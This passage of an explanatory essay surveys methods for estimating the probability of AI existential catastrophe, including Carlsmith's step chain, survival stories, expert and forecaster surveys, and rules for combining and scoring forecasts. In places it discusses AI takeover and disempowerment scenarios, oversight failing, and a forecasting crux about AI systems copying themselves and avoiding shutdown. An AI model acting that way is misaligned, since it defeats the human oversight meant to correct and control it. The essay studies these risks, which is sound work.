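Arbital lists other ways a chain can mislead. People tend to avoid very high probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding more stages. Some stages may also turn out to be unnecessary, as when Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the sixth. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should reason this way.

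Soares applied the objection to Carlsmith's estimate. If people trying to sound reasonable give each step about 50%, then *n* steps produce a probability of 1 in 2^*n*, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between those two figures, and Soares feared that it mostly reflected the number of steps. He suspected himself of the same error. His quick values for all six of Carlsmith's steps multiplied to 69%, below the 77% he had reached with three steps.

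Soares's deeper concern was that the steps may share a cause. In a made-up case, AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and catastrophe requires two events. Each event has a 90% chance if AI is hard to control and a 10% chance if it is easy, so each has a 50% chance overall. A careless forecaster would multiply 50% by 50% to get 25%. But once the first event has happened, there is a 90% chance that AI is hard to control, which raises the chance of the second event to 82%. The correct probability of catastrophe is 50% times 82%, or 41%.

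In his replies, Carlsmith accepted that steps can be linked in this way, but he denied that long chains are always a mistake, because some predictions really do require many things to happen. His example is the prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Multiplying the probabilities is the right method there, and the tiny result is correct. Forecasters therefore need to work out how many separate things a prediction requires, and if several depend on a common cause, they should make that cause a separate step. Carlsmith thought some of his steps had little to do with each other, since how hard AI is to align, for instance, seems mostly unrelated to how soon it arrives. But he was considering a higher probability that trillion-dollar damage would grow into full disempowerment, because a world that suffers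 such damage may well suffer disempowerment too.

Soares agreed that some predictions need many things to happen, but he thought the prediction that humanity survives was one of them. He offered an example without endorsing its numbers. Suppose survival depends on humanity having at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem being fairly easy, and researchers taking it seriously. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, humanity's chance of surviving is 22.5%. Choosing which set of conditions to use involves assuming part of the answer. People who think building such AI normally leads to disaster will tend to multiply the probabilities of the conditions for survival, while those who expect humanity to muddle through, as it has before, will tend to multiply the probabilities of the conditions for disaster.

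We can check whether using more steps lowers the estimate in practice. Carlsmith's three-step version gives 4.6%, almost the same as his six-step version, but he deliberately kept the two consistent and admitted that he had grown used to thinking in six steps. Bates's survey in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* provides somewhat better evidence. Bates asked 42 people from the communities that discuss AI risk for their probability of each step and their overall probability of catastrophe. Both questions assumed that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most intellectual tasks.

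The respondents' average probabilities for the steps multiply to 18.7%, while their average direct answer was 23.2%. Among the 14 who described themselves as at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. Multiplying lowered the answer by about a fifth for the whole group and about a quarter for those 14. That supports Soares's suspicion about the direction of the bias, but the effect is far smaller than he feared. But respondents gave both answers in the same survey, so some may have adjusted one to match the other. We also can't tell from the comparison which figure is closer to the truth.

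### Whether a detailed story seems too likely

A chain can also make a catastrophe seem more likely than it is. Adding detail to a prediction cannot make it more probable, but it often makes it more convincing, because each event seems to explain the next. People commit what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy when they rate a detailed story as more probable than a simpler claim it includes. Someone who has just read how AI could become capable, escape its makers' control and do great damage may find it natural that AI then takes over. They have spent much less time imagining a government seizing the data centres, or other AI systems helping people fight back.

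Carlsmith had a similar doubt about his own work. His whole picture felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future are usually wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. He also noted that the people he talks to most about AI risk are his friends and colleagues, who are far more worried about it than most people.

He tried to allow for both doubts when choosing his probabilities, though he admitted this was difficult. He also pointed out that a forecaster does not escape bias by using fewer steps or giving one overall number. The forecaster may still have a detailed story in mind, and readers will find it harder to see how many things must happen for it to come true.

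This worry is compatible with the multiple-stage objection. A forecaster could overestimate the probability of every step because the story is vivid, and still underestimate the overall probability by overlooking what the steps have in common. The two errors won't necessarily cancel out.

### Starting from survival

The same method can also start from the ways humanity might survive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories* describes four. In a technical plateau, scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity prevents this by banning the research that would lead to it. If AI does become extremely powerful, humanity may still survive through alignment or oversight. Under alignment, the systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity. Under oversight, people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

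Each story has its own difficulty. For a technical plateau to last, science has to stay stuck despite the money and talent companies are putting into AI. Even human-level AI could be dangerous if millions of copies controlled weapons and much of the economy. A ban needs worldwide agreement, but every country and company would gain by breaking it. Alignment is uncertain because people and AI systems may compete for resources and because people plan to keep the systems under control. Oversight has to become more reliable as AI becomes more powerful, and it has to keep working without failure for thousands of years.

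Cappelen and colleagues treat the stories as four layers of protection, any one of which is enough to prevent destruction. The probability of destruction is the probability that the first layer fails, times the probability that the second fails if the first has, and so on. They apply this calculation to the beliefs of several imaginary people. Each percentage below is the chance that a layer works if the ones before it have failed.

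| Imaginary person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist thinks each layer is nine times as likely to fail as the optimist does, so over four layers the pessimist's probability of destruction is 9^4, or 6,561, times the optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist's view unreasonable because every story faces difficulties, and they argue that the risk is significant, for example at least 5%. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, they say, then anyone who puts the risk below 5% must be at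 least 75% confident that alignment or oversight will succeed.

But 75% is not very demanding. Someone who gives alignment an even chance of working, and oversight an even chance if alignment fails, already reaches it. The argument is stronger against very low estimates. Someone who accepts the same 80% and puts the risk at 0.1% has to be 99.5% confident that alignment or oversight would work, and that much confidence needs a good deal of justification.

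Starting from survival does not answer Soares's objection either. The calculation still multiplies the probabilities of four failures to get the probability of destruction, so people who choose middling values will get about 1 in 16. Humanity survives in this calculation if any one of four things goes right, but Soares wanted forecasters to consider a chain in which several things must all go right.

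Breaking the catastrophe into steps changes the effect of leaving something out. In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, a response to Cappelen and colleagues, the philosopher Leonard Dung describes a future with many extremely powerful AI systems, some or all of them misaligned. None can take over because the others would stop it, much as no single human has been able to conquer everyone else. Cappelen and colleagues count this as a kind of oversight. Dung replies that it hardly fits their definition, since people may not be detecting or disabling anything.

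If a forecaster did not think of such a future when choosing a probability for oversight, that probability will be too low and the probability of destruction too high. This matters more than how the future is labelled. Dung adds that a fifth category for "every other way to survive" would not solve the problem, because nobody can sensibly estimate the probability of futures they have not thought of.

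Carlsmith's chain can instead underestimate the risk, because any route to catastrophe he left out, including people misusing AI, would add to the total. Dung therefore treats estimates like Carlsmith's as lower bounds and estimates from survival stories as upper bounds, and recommends making both. If someone's lower bound is 12% and their upper bound is 6%, they know at least one is wrong.

These are bounds only if the probabilities used to calculate them are sound. Someone who is far too hopeful about alignment could produce an "upper bound" well below the true risk. Both estimates also have to concern the same event. Carlsmith's 5% is for permanent disempowerment by 2070, so it cannot be the lower end of a range whose upper end comes from Cappelen and colleagues. They look thousands of years ahead and count humanity as having survived if AI systems rule politically but leave people free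 in their personal lives.

### Ranges in place of single numbers

Since nobody can defend 40% against 35% or 50%, some forecasters replace each number in a chain with a range. An interactive model built in the modelling program Analytica does this for Carlsmith's six steps. Users can enter their own probabilities or choose those of the people who reviewed his report for Open Philanthropy. The model turns each probability into a distribution, which can be as wide as the disagreement among the reviewers, and calculates a distribution for the overall probability of catastrophe. Users can also weight Carlsmith's chain against broader considerations, such as how often past predictions about transformative technologies came true.

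As the ranges around Carlsmith's own values widen, the mean (average) total hardly changes, but the median (middle) total falls from 5% to about 0.75%. Someone looking only at the median might conclude that being less sure of the numbers lowers the risk.

A smaller case shows why. Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and each step's chance is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. This time the steps have no common cause, so learning the chance of one wouldn't change our estimate of the other. The four possible combinations are then equally likely, and they give the catastrophe probabilities of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The median is 9% and the mean is 25%. In 400 worlds, 100 for each combination, we would expect 1 + 9 + 9 + 81 = 100 catastrophes. A person who doesn't know which kind of world this is should therefore use the mean, which is 25% here, however the probabilities are spread.

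Wider ranges lower the median because one low probability makes the product low even if the others are high. If survival, rather than catastrophe, required two steps, wider ranges would lower the median chance of survival, and the same uncertainty would make catastrophe seem more likely. In both cases, the mean stays the same.

Bates used ranges to argue that the people most concerned about AI overestimate the risk. From the survey answers for each step, Bates calculated a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control, if someone builds AGI. Multiplying the survey's averages gives 18.7%, more than ten times as high. The results differ largely because Bates used a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* values together and takes the *n*th root, and applied it to odds instead of probabilities. Low values pull a geometric mean down much further than an ordinary, arithmetic mean. In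 the example with two steps, the geometric mean of the four probabilities is 9%, although the catastrophe happens in 25% of the worlds.

Bates argues that an arithmetic mean is misleading when the possible risks differ so widely, because a few dangerous worlds account for most of the mean. On Bates's figures, we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. That is a good reason to investigate which kind of world we are in, and Bates recommends more research into questions such as whether people could stop an AI that already had substantial resources. But it doesn't justify a lower overall probability of catastrophe, which should include the dangerous worlds in proportion to how likely they are. If a simulation draws each step's probability independently from the survey answers, its arithmetic mean should remain close to 18.7%. The case for geometric means is stronger when pooling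 different people's forecasts, which is a separate problem.

Bates borrowed the approach from an analysis by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord of the chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy. Ranges mattered there because the uncertain quantity was the number of civilisations. The average number can be high even when there is a large chance that ours is the only one, and an estimate made from single values would miss that chance. When the uncertain quantity is already the probability of a catastrophe, only its mean affects the answer.

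Drawing each step's probability separately can also hide a common cause. In the earlier case, where control was either hard or easy for both steps, the probability of catastrophe was 81% or 1%, with a mean of 41%. If a program drew the two probabilities independently, the mean would be 25%. So people who think the difficulties occur together should expect such a program's answer to be too low, even if its average for each step is right.

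### When the argument itself may be wrong

Widening the range of every step doesn't account for the possibility that the chain's basic ideas are mistaken. Carlsmith told Soares that he thought there was some chance that the whole picture of AI systems as roughly rational agents was misguided. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) considers this kind of doubt, called model uncertainty, for disasters that experts have calculated to be extremely unlikely. An expert's calculation gives the probability of the disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The overall probability also depends on how likely the disaster is if the argument is unsound.

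Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Either A is true or it is not, so the probability of X is the sum of two parts:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one times the conditional probability of the other, which gives:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose an argument implies that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.01%, but there is a 5% chance that the argument is unsound, in which case the risk would be 2%. The total risk is then 0.01% × 0.95 + 2% × 0.05, or about 0.11%. That is eleven times the argument's estimate, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound. To keep the total at 0.01% with the same 2% figure, someone would have to be more than 99.5% sure that the argument is sound.

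Expert arguments sometimes fail. In 1954, American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release about 6 megatons of energy. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. But an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so the second part of the formula uses the risk that would remain if the argument were unsound, instead of assuming that disaster is certain.

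Ord and colleagues concluded that the risks from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared could destroy the Earth, were larger than the official estimates. The risks could still be very small. If we would put the risk at one in a billion without a safety argument, a 5% chance that the argument is unsound adds only one in 20 billion. This added risk matters when it is large compared with the argument's own estimate.

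The possibility that an argument is unsound affects near-certain estimates in the same way. Suppose an argument puts the probability of catastrophe at 99.9%, the figure that Yampolskiy gives. If there is a 5% chance that the argument is unsound, and the risk would then be 20%, the overall probability falls to about 96%, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 0.1% to about 4%. Estimates in the middle change less and can move either way. If there is a 30% chance that Carlsmith's approach is misguided, his original 5% becomes 3.8% if the risk in that case is 1%, and 6.5% if it is 10%.

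That remaining risk is hard to estimate because the estimate can't come from the argument in doubt. Historical base rates are little help for AI, since they depend heavily on which years one counts. Most forecasters therefore rely on their own judgement or other people's.

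## Asking experts and forecasters

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining and combining probabilities from specialists. Researchers studying AI risk have mostly questioned people who work on the technology and superforecasters, who have top records in forecasting tournaments, usually on questions that resolve within two years. Nobody in either group has a record of predicting anything like an existential catastrophe. Researchers also use the method for disasters defined by deaths or financial losses, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

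### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has led four surveys of AI researchers since 2016. For the third, in 2023, she and her colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues. They received 2,778 replies and reported them in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This is close to existential catastrophe from AI, with no end date. The 1,321 researchers who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of the answers ran from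 0% to 70%.

Grace's team carried out the fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. The median answer to the same question had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. About a tenth of those invited replied, which left 1,580 people after the team removed some it had invited by mistake. Combining three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. At the other end, a quarter gave 1% or less, on the figures in Hanania, *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

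The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose by only two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, and few choose anything between 5% and 10%, so a modest shift in views can double the median. The results were more than 18 months old when they appeared. Grace's team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it used to compile its list of researchers.

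### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, wanted forecasters to spend months estimating the probability that humanity ends, a question that someone filling in a survey may consider for a few seconds. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and existential risk in general. Participants made their own forecasts, then joined teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another.

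Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to award a prize, so the organisers rewarded participants for writing persuasive reasons and for predicting what the others would forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the probability of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. The two groups differed most about AI. The table gives the median probability that AI causes human extinction by each date.

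| By | Superforecasters | AI experts | AI experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The two groups' estimates get closer, in relative terms, as the period lengthens, so their disagreement is partly, but not entirely, about when AI will become dangerous. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters estimated the risk again, both with and without the assumption that someone builds AGI or similarly transformative AI by 2070. The assumption raised their median from 0.225% to 1%, still only a third of what the AI experts had estimated without it.

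Some participants gave low figures because millions of people live in remote places, and an AI might have little reason to make the effort to reach them. That argument doesn't apply to disempowerment, but the tournament had no question about existential catastrophe as a whole, so 0.38% and 3% leave out any future in which people survive but permanently lose control. It is no surprise that the AI experts' 3% is below the researchers' 5%, since the 5% covers disempowerment and has no end date.

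Participants who gave higher probabilities for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. This seems to reflect general differences in how dangerous people think the world is, or in how willing they are to assign high probabilities to disasters, rather than differences in their knowledge of AI.

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Several later blamed the format, which spread the discussion over 59 questions and about three months, mostly in written comments. One member said only about a third of their team joined in. Forecasting closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the results of the short-range questions resolved since then have not settled which group deserves more trust.

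### Eight weeks of argument

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and a single subject. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and members of the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned group. (Effective altruists try to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many work on AI risk.) The participants read, wrote and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

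At the start of the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Many of the participants who changed their estimates said the arguments they had heard were not the reason. The study found that each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain much of the remaining gap of about 20 percentage points.

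The participants then looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point.

Arithmetic partly explains why a short-range question achieves so little. Suppose a sceptic at 0.12% would go up to 1% if evaluators made that discovery. The sceptic can give the discovery at most a 12% chance, because 12% of 1% is already the full 0.12%. A sceptic therefore cannot expect to see evidence that would greatly raise their estimate, and if that evidence doesn't appear, the estimate can fall very little.

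Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar chances that AI would do severe harm to humanity within the next thousand years, with the sceptics at 30% and the concerned group at 40%.

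That agreement is easy to overstate, because the thousand-year question counted large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction, and humanity could recover from some of those outcomes. Still, someone who expects AI to ruin humanity in 2300 would look like an optimist in any survey that stops at 2100. Several sceptics also said they found their own low estimates worryingly high.

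The groups' dates reflected different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. These two reference classes give very different base rates for AI, and the groups did not find a way to choose between them in eight weeks of discussion. The concerned group also put more trust in arguments with many steps. Its summary of its position began with the point that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, which was also Nate Soares's objection to Carlsmith's chain.

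People who expect the future to resemble the past can cite the historical record, but anyone who expects a break with it has to give an argument, usually a long one. This explains why the concerned group relied on such arguments, so the difference between the groups need not reflect temperament. The explanation doesn't make the arguments any more reliable.

### How the question changes the answer

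People also give different answers to the same question when the wording changes. The most dramatic case comes from a survey of 912 college graduates that the institute ran alongside its tournament. The blogger titotal quotes the results in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Asked for percentages, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5%, and of extinction caused by AI at 2%. In a follow-up survey, the institute first gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X".

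The median estimate for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million. The median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2%, or 1 in 50, to 1 in 30 million, a 600,000-fold drop.

The institute changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which mattered more. People mostly use percentages for things that might well happen, such as rain, and "1 in X" for lotteries and lightning, so each format may shift answers towards its usual range. At least one set of answers must be badly wrong. The second set looks much too low, although that doesn't show that 5% was right. Its figure of 1 in 15 million for all causes together is less than a tenth of what Ord's estimate implies for asteroids and comets alone by 2100.

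Specialists might be less easily swayed, since many had a view before anyone asked them. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on survey methods, Grace defends the researchers' 5% by arguing that someone who meant one in a million but felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%. Grace adds that if 5% meant "almost never", the many answers of 10% or 50% would be hard to interpret. Both arguments are reasonable, but nobody appears to have tested AI researchers with the second format.

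People have trouble estimating very small probabilities in any format. They learn the difference between 30% and 60% from everyday life, but hardly anyone has a feel for the difference between one in a million and one in a billion. In the tournament, the highest superforecaster estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. titotal describes a man who knows little about volcanoes and, trying to be humble, gives a 5% chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 0.007%, some 700 times lower.

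Smaller changes of wording also affect the answers. In the 2023 survey, Grace's team randomly gave some researchers a version that asked only about catastrophes caused by humans' inability to control AI. The median was 10%, twice the median for catastrophes caused by AI advances in general, even though the general question covers every case in the narrower one. Mentioning loss of control may have made the danger easier to picture. In the fourth survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which there would be an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but they gave 2098 for the automation of every occupation, which sounds like much the same thing.

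Even professional writers of forecasting questions can misreport what they asked. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published the first report from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly questions more than 300 experts. The institute reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but it had actually asked the experts what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of what had happened. The institute corrected the report after readers noticed the error.

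An expert's probability of rapid progress can differ from the share of the panel they expect to say that progress was rapid. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expects 85% of the panel to say "rapid" if it happens and 10% to say so if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 10%, or 25%. Another expert might be certain that progress will be moderate, expect a quarter of the panel to say "rapid" anyway, and also write 25%. At least one panellist admitted having misread the question, and nobody knows how many others did. The wording is awkward but sensible, because the institute can count the panel's votes in 2030, when people may still be arguing about whether progress was rapid.

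### Borrowed numbers

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just seen. People who estimate AI risk have usually seen several earlier estimates. The tournament's background reading on AI listed seven forecasts, four of them exactly 5%. One participant, who had given 22% for extinction, suspected that others treated Ord's 10% as the most extreme respectable opinion and did not want to go above it. Another recalled that perhaps an eighth of his group had taken Carlsmith's chain and put in their own numbers.

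The superforecasters could read the same list and still ended at 0.38%, so an anchor doesn't keep everyone close to it. But titotal points out how a single guess can become a consensus. A prominent thinker says 5%, a few colleagues stay close to that, and newcomers see that all the informed people say about 5%. If the first guess had been 0.1%, the informed people might all be saying that instead. Rosenberg and colleagues found something similar in participants' own accounts. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds.

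Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question from the 2023 survey, word for word, five times each. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models gave between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers to the same question varied five times as much. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures, from 7% for a typical model at the lowest prices to about 13% at the highest. Nearly 90% of the answers named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

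The models' agreement on roughly 10% is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 people who had each studied the matter alone, because developers trained the models on much the same text and then adjusted their behaviour by similar methods. That text probably includes the published surveys and people's comments on them. Surveys, experts or forecasters appear in 18% of the models' explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans. He also used only one prompt, in English.

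Shared errors can make an average of many estimates much less reliable. If *n* estimates are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, statistical theory implies that their average is only as reliable as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. 241 models would count as 241 independent estimates if *r* were zero, about ten if it were 0.1, and two if it were 0.5. Kauk did not estimate *r*, and nobody could without knowing the true risk, but it is surely well above zero. The formula also applies to people, so a hundred forecasters who have read the same three reports count as far fewer than a hundred independent forecasters.

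### Who answers

Who is asked can change the result as much as how the question is worded. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk by Soares about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They used nearly the same question that had produced a median answer of 5% among AI researchers. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

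Kestin and Soares give several reasons why the audience's estimates differed from the researchers'. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Kestin and Soares had also added an instruction to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, which makes the answer a conditional probability, and they had people choose from ranges instead of writing in a number. The ten self-described experts reacted differently from the rest of the audience. None raised their estimate and two lowered it, though ten people are too few to show much.

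Other samples have similar problems. Before a 2026 meeting for leading figures in existential risk, 59 attendees gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. People who have made the subject their career would be expected to give high estimates, whether they chose it because the risk is high or their choice of career has shaped their view of the risk. The non-profit Palisade Research has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies, including one who puts the chance of extinction at about 50%. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that it found the interviewees through its own contacts and that those who agreed to take part were mostly people with something to say.

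In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so comparing the two groups partly means comparing two social circles. About half the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

Grace's surveys are less exposed to this problem, because her team invited everyone it could reach from a fixed list and didn't mention risk in the invitation. About 15% replied in 2023. If everyone who ignored the invitation would have said 0%, only about 7% of the people on the list would put the risk at 5% or more, but that is very unlikely. Nearly everyone who started the survey finished it, including the questions about extinction, so few can have quit because they objected to the subject. Researchers who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave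 a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. The figure therefore does not come from campaigners volunteering in large numbers, but it is also hard to attribute to expertise.

Some people refuse to give a number. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put it between 60% and 80%, and others called it low. A third group thought too little was known to estimate it, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Narayanan and Kapoor largely share that last view. An average leaves these people out, so if sceptics refuse more often than others, it will overstate how high people think the risk is.

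### Combining the answers

Suppose five forecasters who seem equally well informed give probabilities of 0.01%, 0.5%, 3%, 10% and 60%. Someone who needs one number could take the mean (14.7%) or the median (3%).

A third option is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 60% becomes 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Multiplying the five odds and taking the fifth root gives about 0.0192, which converts back to a probability of 0.0192/1.0192, or about 1.9%.

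The highest of the three results is nearly eight times the lowest, even though all three come from the same forecasts. The results also differ in how much they change when one forecaster revises their forecast.

| Rule | Original forecasts | 0.01% becomes one in a million | 60% becomes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 14.7% | 14.7% | 20.7% |
| Median | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.9% | 0.8% | 2.7% |

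The mean is correct if exactly one forecaster has the right probability and each is equally likely to be that person. The same reasoning favoured the mean for ranges in a chain of steps. The mean also keeps totals consistent. If extinction and permanent disempowerment are separate outcomes, the group's mean probabilities for the two add up to its mean probability that either happens.

The median estimates for separate outcomes need not add up to the median estimate for their total. If three people respectively give extinction 1%, 1% and 10%, and disempowerment 10%, 1% and 1%, the median for each outcome is 1%, but their totals are 11%, 2% and 11%, with a median of 11%.

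One person can largely determine the mean. The forecaster who said 60% contributes 12 of the 14.7 points, so the mean would still be 12% if the other four all said zero. The mean is acceptable if that forecaster has a one-in-five chance of being right, but misleading if they misread the question or wanted to make a point.

The median protects against this, because nobody can move it far by exaggerating, and it stays the same whether the lowest answer is one in ten thousand or one in a trillion. But it also ignores how worried the most worried forecasters are, which is a lot of information to discard when estimating the risk of a catastrophe. The top two forecasters could both raise their estimates to 99% and the median would still be 3%.

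The case for the geometric mean of odds is that it fits how evidence changes a probability. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs, new evidence multiplies the odds. If all five forecasters learn something that doubles their odds, the geometric mean of their odds also doubles, so the result is 3.7% whether the forecasts are combined before or after the news. The arithmetic mean gives 20.0% if the forecasts are updated and then averaged, but 25.6% if they are averaged first and the odds on that average are then doubled. The geometric mean also treats a move from 0.01% to 0.1% as about as large as a move from 1% to 10%, which makes sense if people's errors are multiplicative, as they would be when each person multiplies the probabilities of several uncertain steps.

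A geometric mean gives great influence to very small numbers, which people handle worst. A single answer of 0% makes the result zero, whatever the other answers are, and several superforecasters in the tournament answered 0%. Grace suspects that many of the researchers' answers of 0% and 1% stand for tiny fractions of a percent. This would change a geometric mean enormously, though she notes that it makes no difference to the median and almost none to the mean.

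None of the three rules is right when forecasters hold separate pieces of evidence. Suppose two people both start at 10%, and each then learns a different reassuring fact that halves the odds. Each now estimates 5.3%, so all three rules give 5.3%. Someone who knew both facts would halve the odds twice and estimate 2.7%. This problem matters less for AI than for many subjects, because forecasters mostly know the same facts and disagree about what they imply.

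When respondents disagree deeply, a single combined estimate may not represent anyone's view. The final medians from Rosenberg and colleagues' two groups were 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned participants. The mean of these medians is about 10%, which is far above the sceptics' median and half the concerned group's. The geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%, which is far from both. The result also depends on who is recruited. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 people for each side, but if three-quarters of the participants had been concerned, the mean of the two medians, weighted by group size, would have been 15%.

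Publishing the experts' and forecasters' figures side by side, with the spread within each group, is more informative than publishing a single combined figure. Someone who has to act on one probability must still decide how much weight to give each group. The natural basis would be each group's record on forecasts of this kind, but no forecast about 2100 can be checked yet.

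## Checking forecasts that may never be scored

Weather forecasters can build up a record quickly. If they give a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, they learn the next day whether it rained. After a few hundred forecasts, anyone can check whether it rained on about 30% of the days they gave a 30% chance. Researchers grade such records with scoring rules, which are formulas that turn a probability and an outcome into a score.

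### The Brier and logarithmic rules

The Brier score of a forecast is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

The logarithmic score is −ln(*p*) if the event happens and −ln(1 − *p*) if it does not, so a 70% forecast scores 0.36 or 1.20. The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, but an infinite logarithmic score, which no later success can offset.

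Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. If someone believes the probability is *q* and reports *p*, their expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on *p*, and it is smallest when *p* = *q*.

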